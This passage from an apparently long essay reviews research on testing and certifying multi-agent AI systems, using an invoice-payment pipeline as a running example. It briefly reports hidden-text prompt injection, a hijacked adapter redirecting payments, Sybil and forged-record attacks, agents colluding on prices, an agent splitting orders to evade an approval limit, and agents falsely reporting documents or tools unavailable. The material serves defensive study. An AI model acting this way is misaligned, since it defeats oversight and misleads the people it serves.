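*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising agents across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same tools and total budget. In the independent design, several agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator cross-checks its sub-agents. In the decentralised design, agents debate with one another, and the hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some debate.

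| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The amplification figure of 17.2 estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that 17 times as many tasks fail. The independent agents failed 63.0% of their tasks and the single agent 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification figure also didn't predict success once Kim and colleagues had controlled for the other measures.

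Cross-checking seems to have roughly offset the harm of splitting the work up. On average the centralised design did no better than one agent, but results varied widely by task. It raised the score on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, from 34.9% to 63.1%. It lowered the score on a planning game, where each move depended on the last and messages used up the budget, from 56.8% to 28.2%. On a short sequential job like paying an invoice, a coordinator's checks may add too much overhead to be worthwhile.

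### What companies do in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. At 95% accuracy per step, a five-step run has no errors 77% of the time, so short runs leave the reviewer fairly little to fix.

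Human review was part of the evaluation in 74% of systems, and review by a model in 52%. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge combined it with human review. Some sent experts the judge's low-confidence cases and a random sample of its high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal errors that the judge misses.

Most of these companies had not shown that their components were highly reliable. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and instead limited the harm a failure could cause. The study can't show that these limits caused the success, since it includes few failed projects for comparison. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025. Still, the study does show that working systems reached their users without following Reliability First.

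Human reviewers have their own values of d and f. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people, like models, had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invention. False alarms also take up a larger share of reviewers' work as the system improves. With the 95% reader and the check described earlier, 475 of the 925 rejected records are correct. If the reader were 99.9% accurate and the check unchanged, about 500 of 509 would be correct. A clerk who finds one real error in every 57 alarms may well start approving flagged records without looking.

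### Actions that a retry cannot undo

Work has to meet a higher standard before a system makes a payment or deletes data, because an error there may be permanent, while an error in a draft record only requires another attempt.

How reliable a payment must be to skip human review depends on the loss from a mistake. Suppose a clerk's review costs €10 and always finds the right answer. Paying without review is cheaper only if the chance of error times the loss is below €10. If a mistake costs €100 to put right, the payment needs to be right 90% of the time, so a reader that is right 95% of the time is good enough without any check. If a mistake permanently loses €5,000, the payment must be right 99.8% of the time, or 499 to 1, and the check that raises the odds to 180 to 1 is no longer enough. Adding an independent check of the same quality would bring the odds to about 1,700 to 1, but a check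 that misses the same errors might add almost nothing. Comparing the bank account with a register of suppliers is better than asking the same model again, because the register is separate evidence.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) gives an extreme version of this result, in which the best number of attempts is zero if false successes are harmful enough. Easy tasks pass the test within a few attempts, so an answer that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be a false success on a hard task.

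The last check also has to examine the payment instruction, since the payer can drop a zero after every earlier check has passed. Retrying can also lead to paying twice if the bank carries out an instruction but its confirmation gets lost. To prevent this, the retry has to carry the same unique number as the original instruction, so that the bank can refuse the duplicate.

Often the easiest solution is to make the action reversible or not let the agent take it. A company can hold payments for a day before release, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after a month. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read but not change anything. One agent proposed repairs to live systems for engineers to carry out, and another rewrote code in a copy of the system, where software tested each change before merging it. Such limits reduce what the agent can do alone,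 but they let a company use a component whose errors it can't yet measure well enough to trust it with payments.

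## Whether tests of the modules can vouch for the whole

Engineers rarely test a large system, such as a bank's software, in every situation it could meet, because they would never finish. They test its parts and the connections between them, and use the results to judge whether the whole will work. Anyone who thinks this method fails for language models has to explain what is different about them.

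### Unit tests and integration tests

Programmers call a test of one small piece of code a unit test, and it helps them locate faults. An integration test runs two or more pieces together, for instance by passing the reader's own records to the checker. It finds mismatches between the pieces, such as the earlier one over whether a total includes sales tax.

Testing pieces separately saves a lot of work when they interact in only a few known ways. Suppose the reader must handle 20 page layouts, the checker 20 kinds of contract clause and the payer 20 kinds of bank account. Testing every combination takes 8,000 cases, while testing each piece separately takes 60. Unit tests can also create situations that rarely arise when the whole system runs. If the reader swaps two digits of an account number once in 10,000 invoices, the company would wait about 20 weeks to see how the checker handles that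 mistake, but it could write 100 such records in an afternoon. These advantages are a good reply to Whole Only, the claim that only tests of the whole system count as evidence.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, apply the same reasoning to systems that write code. They built one called NS2, in which one agent splits a feature request into smaller jobs, others write the code, and others review and test it. A single task can take hours, and after a failure developers may have to change one component at a time and run the task again. They therefore want benchmarks to score the components as well as the whole. They regard results from real use, such as whether a change survives in production, as the closest to the truth, but those results take days or weeks to arrive and can seldom be traced to one component.

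The same model can perform very differently in different systems. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% with nine different scaffolds, the programs that run it as an agent. A company therefore can't tell how well its system will perform from the model's published score. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* that honesty tests of a model can likewise inform a judgement about the agents built on it but can't settle how each of them will behave.

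Ordinary code has two properties that make modular testing fairly safe. It usually gives the same output for the same input, so a passed test remains valid until somebody edits the code. Its pieces also exchange data in fixed formats, so a programmer can list what may pass between them. A model call has neither property by default, since it may answer the same input differently each time, and a free-text message can contain almost anything. A model that reads an invoice and fills in twelve fields is closer to ordinary code than one that writes a paragraph about it, so the company can learn more from testing the parts separately.

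### When the parts determine the whole

When every stage has to be right, the chain's success rate is the product of the conditional rates introduced earlier:

probability that the chain is right = P(reader right) × P(checker right, given that the reader was right) × P(payer right, given that both were right)

The company therefore has to test each stage on what the stages before it really produce.

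Suppose the reader gets 950 of 1,000 invoices right, and the checker, tested separately on records that a clerk typed for the same invoices, gets 960 right. Multiplying 95% by 96% predicts that both stages will be right on 91.2% of invoices. But if 20 of the checker's 40 failures are on invoices that the reader also gets wrong, because some invoices are confusing for both, then the checker fails on only 20 of the 950 correctly read invoices. Both stages are then right on 93.0% of invoices, more than the separate test results predicted.

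They can also be too optimistic. If the reader's records leave out something that the clerk's included, such as a deposit already paid, and the checker gets another 60 invoices wrong as a result, both stages are right on only 87.0% of invoices. In the pipelines that hid a mathematics problem from their later stages, incomplete messages reduced accuracy by far more than this.

The product is exact only if no stage can repair an earlier error. If the checker sometimes catches a misreading and sends the invoice to a clerk, the company needs a second figure for the later stages:

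P(system right) = P(reader right) × P(rest right, given reader right) + P(reader wrong) × P(rest right, given reader wrong)

If the reader is right on 95% of invoices, and the later stages are right on 98% of its correct records and fix 60% of its wrong ones, the system is right on 96.1% of invoices. As with any check, the company has to measure the 60% on the reader's real mistakes.

The company can run the reader on 1,000 old invoices, save its records and use them to test the checker. This is still a modular test. It doesn't involve the payer, and because the company knows which records are correct, it can tell the checker's faults from the reader's. However, the test set is specific to that reader. If the company replaces the reader, it has to make a new set and test every later stage again, whereas if it replaces the payer, it only has to test the new payer. The rule is also much easier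 to apply to a pipeline than to a team of agents. In a team, the checker might get a record from the reader, from another sub-agent or from its own earlier attempt, and a good result with one source doesn't show that it will do well with the others.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is meant to remove this dependence on a particular predecessor. The reader's contract might assume a legible invoice from a known supplier and guarantee a record with the total including tax, the amount already paid and the bank account. The checker's contract would assume such a record. The company could then test the checker on any records that fit this description, and later change the reader without retesting the checker, provided the new reader meets the same guarantee.

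This works only if the guarantee covers everything that affects the next stage. A contract that mentions the total but not the deposit would not fix the deposit problem. The mix of records matters too. Suppose the checker is right on 99% of one-page invoices and 90% of longer ones. Two readers could both meet their guarantee, but if one rejects most of the longer invoices and the other accepts them, the checker will have a different error rate with each. To get an accuracy figure for the checker that holds with any reader, the company has to show that the checker is accurate enough on every kind of record the contract allows, or write the mix into the contract.

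*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works out such a chain of contracts for a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if necessary and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model writes the plan, which must then pass three layers of checks.

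| Layer | When it decides | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | The plan follows the request and the home's rules, and visits only authorised rooms | Rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational | Once sensors have reported | The robot acts only in conditions for which somebody has certified it | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
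| Functional | While the robot moves | No collision and no excessive force | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. The user layer guarantees a plan with only authorised rooms, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees permitted conditions and a speed limit, which the functional layer assumes. Messages also travel upwards, so if somebody has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports the obstacle and the model can write a new plan.

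Each guarantee holds only with some probability. In the paper's illustration, the three layers taken separately succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. Without assuming independence, one can conclude from these figures only that the chance of all three succeeding is between 77% and 90%. To get a single answer, Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the operational layer succeeds on 94% of the plans for which the user layer has succeeded, and that the functional layer succeeds in 96% of the cases in which both earlier layers have. The result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%. The later layers do better here because the user layer has removed some troublesome plans, but Bensalem and colleagues say that whether this happens in a real deployment has to be measured.

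One weak layer limits the success rate of the whole chain. If poor sensors cut the operational layer's success to 75%, the chain's guaranteed minimum falls from 77% to 62%. Raising the other two layers to 99% brings it back only to 73%.

The paper's title calls this architecture "structurally required", because no check can use information that doesn't exist yet. The caregiver's request, for example, doesn't show whether Room 15 will be free. This is a good argument for checking at several moments, but a weaker one for three separate layers, because Bensalem and colleagues count a single program that checks at three moments as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their practical reason for wanting visible boundaries is that an outsider can then measure each layer. The idea also applies to invoices, although processing them involves no physical movement. Before any invoice arrives, the company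 can check that the person who started the run had the authority to do so. It can compare the supplier with its register once the reader has produced a record, and look for a duplicate just before the payment leaves.

### What stands between the bound and a certificate

Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification because several problems keep them from being used as certificates yet. One is that each step of an agent's run depends on the text so far, so 1,000 steps from ten runs are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials. Another is that if several layers use the same model, one misunderstanding can make all of them fail. Statisticians have methods for some kinds of dependence, but none that handles dependent steps, different kinds of layer and shared failures together.

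Uncertainty also accumulates when stages are tested separately. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that three stages together fail less than 3% of the time, and allows each stage a 1% failure rate. Each of the three conclusions could be wrong, so the company has to divide its 5% risk of error among them. Every stage then needs 408 flawless tests, or 1,224 in all. Ninety-nine flawless runs of the whole chain would support the same claim with about a quarter as many model calls. Testing the stages separately is worth the extra calls if the company can reuse the results, for example when only the payer changes.

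Drift is a further problem because an ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. If suppliers start sending photographs instead of scans, the reader's contract no longer applies, even if the reader handles most photographs well. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts that weaken gradually, allowing a slightly higher failure rate for a slightly unusual input. This requires measuring how far an input is from what the contract allows. Engineers can do that for speeds and delays, but nobody has a good way to do it for meaning. "Payment is due on receipt of the goods" and "payment is due on receipt of the invoice" differ by one word, and a checker that confuses them will approve payments too early.

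Finally, the architecture covers only a single agent. The user layer compares a plan with a person's request, but it doesn't certify messages from other agents. Such a message can mislead an agent without containing any forbidden instruction, for instance by presenting true facts selectively. Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that would trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it, but they leave its design to future work. This is a large gap here because the company wants to link agents together.

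### Rules about actions

Contracts are already useful for properties that ordinary code can check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each proposed call against written rules. A rule can refer to the tool, the values the agent sends to it, the caller's permissions, running totals and the order of earlier calls. If a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42, ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even if it was approved. No language model helps decide whether to block a call, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same result.

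The memory of earlier calls matters because a sequence can be wrong even if each call in it is acceptable. An agent might make three transfers when the rules allow two, or edit a customer's file after a money-laundering check that should have frozen it. A filter that examines one call at a time can't catch either fault, but ContrAgent caught both.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The procedures permitted some requests and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

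| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

They then switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With the rules only in its instructions, the agent blocked 45% of the forbidden tasks, down from 94%. With ContrAgent, it still blocked 98% but completed only 68% of the permitted tasks. This is strong evidence against Reliability First for the properties that such rules cover, because the weaker model made the system with ContrAgent less useful but no less safe.

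The rules still have to cover the danger. Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, and ContrAgent recognised about 75% of them. They attribute almost all of the misses to gaps in the rules rather than mistakes in applying them. In another test, emails and web pages contained hidden text meant to redirect agents. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the text only distracted the agent or changed what it wrote to the user. Rules about tool calls can't prevent such attacks, because they involve no malicious tool call.

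Contracts can also reveal faults that a test of final results misses. In recorded customer-service conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule of procedure in at least one attempt. Most of these breaches were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues left that rule out of the count, Claude completed 19% to 59% of tasks without a breach in any attempt.

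### When each control passes and the payment is still wrong

Safeguards are components too, and they can fail in combination. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a gateway that approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9", based on a verified invoice. An adapter, the program that translates the request for the bank, must replace the name with an account number. If the adapter is faulty or hijacked and inserts an attacker's account, the money goes to the attacker even though every control works as designed. The adapter's digital signature is valid, the payment tool is on the approved list, and the final permit matches the instruction exactly, because the system issued the permit after the substitution.

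No check on the connection confirmed that the account number belongs to merchant 9. CONTINUITY adds contracts that list which fields a component must not change, which it may change, and under what rule. The adapter may replace a name with an account number only if a trusted directory has signed that pairing. A later program checks the signature before the payment is sent.

Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks of 32 kinds in four fields, including email and payments. A system with an approving gateway and a final permit, but no check on what happened between them, carried out 65.6% of the harmful actions. The full system carried out none and completed all 700 legitimate tasks. Removing one of its checks usually let 4 to 24 of the 128 combinations of attack and field succeed.

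These results show that Zheng and Yang's design blocks the faults it targets. They don't show how often such faults occur, because the tests involved no language model. Zheng and Yang also run ZAST.AI, the company whose system they were testing. CONTINUITY preserves facts but doesn't establish that they are correct. If the verified invoice lists €7,120 because somebody misread €6,310, the system will pass the wrong figure to the bank unchanged.

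### Proofs, and the judgements they leave out

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further and require the agent to prove that each action complies with the agreement. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. With each tool call, it submits a formal proof that the call respects these limits whatever the tool's response. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof is invalid. The Airlock would refuse any attempt to send the passport elsewhere, whatever the agent's reason, because no valid proof exists for that call.

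Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold for any agent, even a malicious one, provided that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as specified and the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do. The limits therefore depend on how accurately the tools are modelled rather than on the agent's reliability. If a booking service adds a fee that its model leaves out, the family may pay more than €2,000 despite a flawless proof.

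Their method for combining modules is the clearest case of separate guarantees establishing a property of the whole. Suppose the company pays through two banks. The module for each bank guarantees that real spending through that bank never exceeds the amount the module has recorded, and the contract requires the two recorded amounts to add up to no more than €100,000. Total spending then can't exceed €100,000, whatever the agents do and however their errors are correlated. The argument doesn't rely on probabilities, but it covers only modules that control separate resources. Two modules drawing on one account would need a further argument.

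No formula defines whether a hotel suits a family. For such questions, the parties agree in advance on an "expert", such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and accept its verdict as true. This settles who decides and stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets the rating it wants. But the rating can still be wrong, and a hotel could write its description to get a better one. A contract can also be precise but wrong. If it requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, the agent can prove that it has met every clause even though the trip is useless. The paper develops the method for one agent under one contract and doesn't test it in practice, including whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough.

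Applied to the invoice system, the three approaches divide its requirements roughly as follows.

| Requirement | Can a contract enforce it? | What the contract relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The checker approves before the payer pays | Yes | A complete log of actions |
| Payments stay below a weekly limit | Yes | A correct running total, including fees |
| Money goes only to registered accounts | Yes | An accurate register |
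| The payer pays the account that the checker approved | Yes | A trusted record of every permitted change |
| The record matches the page | Only in part | Somebody or something that reads the page correctly |
| A summary of a supplier's letter is true and leaves out nothing important | Not yet | Somebody's judgement, or a model's |

A contract can require a source for every figure in a summary, which makes invented figures harder to pass on. But it can't establish whether the summary's interpretation of a figure is correct, or whether a missing sentence would have changed the decision. For those properties, the company still needs to know the error rates and how they combine.

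### An estimate for a whole system from tests of three models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tried to calculate a system's failure rate from tests of its components. The system looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, such as "highly flammable liquid and vapour". One agent finds the substance's page at the European Chemicals Agency, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the statements. The researchers added redundancy only to the last job, by giving it to three models and keeping each statement that a majority reported.

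They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. An answer counted as correct only if its list of hazard statements matched the agency's exactly. They assumed that in use, 20% of substances would have one hazard statement and 80% would have several.

| System | Failures with one statement | Failures with several | Estimated failure rate in use |
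|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the models' tests | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, fitted to the observed votes | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Each range comes from trying many starting assumptions in the statistical model. The ranges leave out the uncertainty from having tested so few substances.

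The lower end of the calculated range is easy to reproduce. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, so the vote goes wrong mainly when Gemini and Qwen both fail. If they fail independently, both fail on about 4.3% of the substances with several statements (10.1% × 42.9%). Those substances are 80% of the total, so this amounts to 3.5% of all substances. The researchers add 0.1% for failures of the voting program itself.

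On these figures, the vote is much better than Gemini or Qwen alone but probably no better than GPT-5-mini alone, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. A developer who knows which model is best may do better using it alone, but the vote gives a developer who doesn't know some protection against choosing a weak one. Tunctürk and colleagues advise developers to compare a redundant system with its best member rather than with the average one.

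### The voter and the shared cause

The calculation has two terms that simpler treatments of voting leave out. One is the voter's own failure rate, v:

system failure rate = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two of the three models fail)

Adding more models can't bring the system's failure rate below v. At v = 0.1%, this limit hardly matters. At 5%, the calculated range for the vote rises to 8.3–10.8%, which is about as bad as using Gemini alone. Developers should therefore test the program that combines the answers as carefully as they test the models.

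The other term stands for a common cause of failure, such as a flaw in the prompt that all three models share. Tunctürk and colleagues let a fraction γ of the best model's failures hit all three models together, and treat the rest as independent. Raising γ from 0 to 1 changes the estimate only from 3.6%–6.2% to 3.6%–7.2%. This small change is less reassuring than it may look, because it follows largely from defining the term by the failures of the best model, which hardly ever failed.

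The term leaves out the overlap that matters most here, between Gemini's failures and Qwen's. If GPT-5-mini never fails and the other two never fail on the same substance, the vote fails only when the voting program does, which is 0.1% of the time. If Qwen fails whenever Gemini does, the vote fails about 8.2% of the time. The models' separate results fit both cases equally well, so testing each model alone can't show how good the vote is. A developer has to look at which inputs the models fail on together.

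If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently in the experiment, both would have been expected to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. That is weak evidence that one model is less likely to fail when the other does, because the failures were clustered by substance. All of Gemini's mistakes concerned one substance, and Qwen's concerned three. If those substances were drawn at random from the seven with several statements, there would be a four in seven chance of no overlap.

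### How far the calculation vouches for the system

The calculated range overlaps the range from the observed votes, though the calculation was somewhat too pessimistic. This is encouraging for the modular position, since a developer with only the three models' separate results would have got roughly the right answer. But both ranges come from the same runs. Tunctürk and colleagues call the comparison a consistency check, because a prediction would require making the estimate from some substances and comparing it with votes on new ones.

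The 267 valid runs covered only nine substances, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ten runs on acetone, for example, provide little evidence about benzene. When the researchers counted each substance as one trial, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4% to 33.5%, and the calculated range for the vote widened to 4.8% to 40.7%. These ranges overlap so much that the data can't show which system is better. The substances also weren't a random sample, and the models may have remembered some of the classifications instead of reading them.

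The study also did not test the whole chain. The researchers gave the models saved copies of the right pages instead of the first two agents' output. If the first agent had opened the page for ethanol instead of methanol, all three models could have read it perfectly and agreed on the wrong hazards. To account for the first two agents, a developer would have to return to the conditional rule and measure how often the models are right on the pages those agents actually deliver.

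The single wrong vote came from a part of the system that the calculation left out. Gemini's server returned an error for one run on acetone, so the voting program fell back on the other two models and kept only the statements that both reported. One of them had missed a statement, so the vote dropped it. Server errors lost 3 of Gemini's 90 calls during the experiment. If that rate is typical, and Qwen continues to fail on 43% of substances with several statements, the fallback alone would add about one percentage point to the system's failure rate. A developer can easily add this to the formula once someone notices it. But the researchers had excluded the lost calls from the models' own results as infrastructure errors, so those results did not show the problem.

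## Failures that appear only when models are combined

The hazard statement in the chemical experiment went missing for ordinary reasons, which a developer could have found by examining the parts closely. Many critics of modular testing make the stronger claim that connecting agents creates kinds of failure that none of the agents has alone. If they are right, testing single models will miss those failures, however thorough the tests are.

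### What counts as a new kind of failure

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose a strict definition of emergent risk in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*. The risk must come from the way models interact, make the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable, and be impossible to observe in tests of a single model.

The last condition rules out many failures. A supplier's agent can trick the company's payer only if both agents exist, but the company can find the weakness by testing the payer alone. It can send the payer a scripted message about a new bank account and see whether it pays. Bisconti and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how many failures meet the definition.

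Reid and colleagues also distinguish failures that interaction makes more or less common from failures that it introduces. They describe six failure modes for agents within one organisation. The table lists their invented example of each, alongside what tests of the individual agents would probably show.

| Failure mode | Example | What tests of single agents would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. Other agents then order materials, book overtime and reserve trucks for ten times the real demand. | The misreading, but not its cost |
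| Communication failures | An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent writing public notices takes this to mean "fixed", and residents overload the substation. | Nothing wrong, unless the test uses the other agent's real messages |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new scheme. | The blind spot, if the test includes such a scheme |
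| Conformity bias | One agent in a planning group pushes for a social media campaign, and the others drop better options to agree with it. | The tendency, if the tester imitates a confident colleague |
| Deficient theory of mind (poor assumptions about what other agents know or will do) | Two agents learn that demand will surge. One orders a huge stock, while the other raises prices by 250%, which kills the demand. | Two sensible decisions |
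| Mixed motives | One agent wants full shelves and another wants low spending. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. | Perhaps the order splitting, but not the escalation that led to it |

Only some of these failures are strictly new. A cascade starts with one agent's error, and a monoculture is a case of correlated errors, so both change how often a known fault causes harm or how much harm it causes. The substation example resembles the earlier mix-up over whether a total includes tax, and the company could find the fault by giving one agent real messages from the other.

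Conformity needs a group, but a tester can simulate the group by sending an agent a confident wrong opinion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an actual forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

The stock and pricing agents are a better example of a new kind of failure. Ordering more stock and raising the price are each reasonable responses to rising demand. Both agents could score 100% on their own tests and still leave the company with a warehouse full of unsold goods. The mistake was to let them act on the same forecast without coordinating. Like the tax mix-up, the example counts against Modules Suffice without supporting Reliability First.

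### What goes wrong in recorded runs

The best-known attempt to count these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, it covers more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents, and sorts the failures into 14 modes.

Six experts developed the categories by labelling traces by hand and revising the definitions until they agreed closely, reaching 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues then built a model-based judge to label more traces.

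*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of MAST, 42% of failures were attributed to how developers had specified the system, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to poor checking of the work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists later figures, in which misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%.

Most of the failures in that category don't require several agents. A lone agent can also drift away from the task (7.4%), fail to ask for clarification (6.8%) or restart a conversation (2.2%). The listed modes that clearly require another agent are ignoring its input (1.9%) and withholding information from it (0.8%). These figures probably understate the effect of combining agents, because an agent may drift off its task as a result of what another agent told it. But they suggest that most failures are ordinary faults.

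Patel and colleagues quote the MAST researchers' view that better models alone won't remove these failures, because even capable agents can fail as a group if they are badly organised. MAST's traces can't settle whether better models would be enough, because they come from models of roughly GPT-4o's generation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST's labels to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved faulty work in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. The fault persists in newer models, but it isn't enough on its own to cause failure, since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained it.

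The share of failures due to each cause also varies a great deal between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed runs of three systems by hand. Incorrect code caused 48% of the failures in one and 46% in another, but none in the third, which investigates faults in running software. Dividing the task badly caused 34% of the failures in the first system and none in the other two.

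Failure percentages also depend on the categories used. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 65 types, and 63% of the failures fell into types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Labels assigned by a model may also be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges could assign different detailed causes to the same failure even when given the same evidence and definitions. A company therefore can't use MAST's percentages to predict how its own system will fail.

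### Agents that work for different organisations

MAST and the Gradient Institute's first report cover only agents that serve a common purpose. In August 2026 the institute extended its analysis to agents that belong to different organisations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the new report and summarises it in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The report distinguishes agents controlled by one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet in the open with no common authority.

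According to the summary, none of the failures is entirely new, yet "entirely new types of failure" emerge when agents interact. Both can be true, because a failure such as price collusion is impossible for a lone agent but familiar among people. Suppose two shops' agents watch each other's prices. One raises its price by $1 and the other matches the increase instead of undercutting it, so the first raises its price again. Customers end up paying more, although neither shop asked for this and the agents never exchanged a message.

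A shop could test its agent against a scripted competitor, but the result would depend on the script. The agent might never get a chance to collude with a competitor that always undercuts it. The script would have to imitate the agents that competitors actually use, and the shop may not know what those are.

Agents on open networks also face Sybil attacks, in which one agent pretends to be many. A supplier's agent might register four identities that praise one another, giving the supplier an excellent but worthless reputation. A company's agent that trusts this reputation could read the scores perfectly and still choose badly.

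*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. In each scenario, every agent served a different person or organisation, had its own private documents, and could not finish the task alone. They derived 20 failure modes from these runs.

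Agents often failed to contact anybody, even when they had a directory of the other agents. Whether they contacted another agent depended mainly on whether the task named the documents that agent held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

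No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated calculations. One agent said it had no access to the web, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable participant, unless the system itself carries out the checks. Many of the documents were private, so an agent may often have had no way to check a claim except by asking the agent that made it.

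Some of these failures resemble single-agent faults. For example, an agent that reports a document missing without asking the agent that holds it is much like one that never opens the right folder. Submitting work before a question has been answered is harder to reproduce with one agent, because the failure requires someone else who hasn't replied yet. The researchers built the scenarios to expose such problems, so the runs show that current models have them but not how often they would arise in ordinary business.

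The same study also shows a risk of relying on Whole Only. A group of agents can produce a correct document while one of them leaks its client's confidential information, and a score for the document won't reveal the leak. The researchers therefore judge each agent separately by whether it served its own client. When the agents belong to different companies, nobody may be able to test the whole system. For example, the invoice company can't run thousands of trials on a supplier's agent without the supplier's consent.

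### A strong model that depends on a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied a case in which a strong model's own test results are misleading. They had two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, answer 180 questions from stores of files about fictional events. Each store contained a genuine record with the right answer and at least one forged record supporting a wrong one. The orchestrator, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, either searched the files itself or relied on a sub-agent's report. The weaker sub-agents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

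The table shows how many of the 180 questions ended with the forged answer. The letters stand for different types of forgery, and a dash means the researchers did not run that test.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads, working alone | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, A | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, B | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
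| Codex, A | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, C | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, B | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, C | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Claude Code, D | 175 | – | 173 | – |
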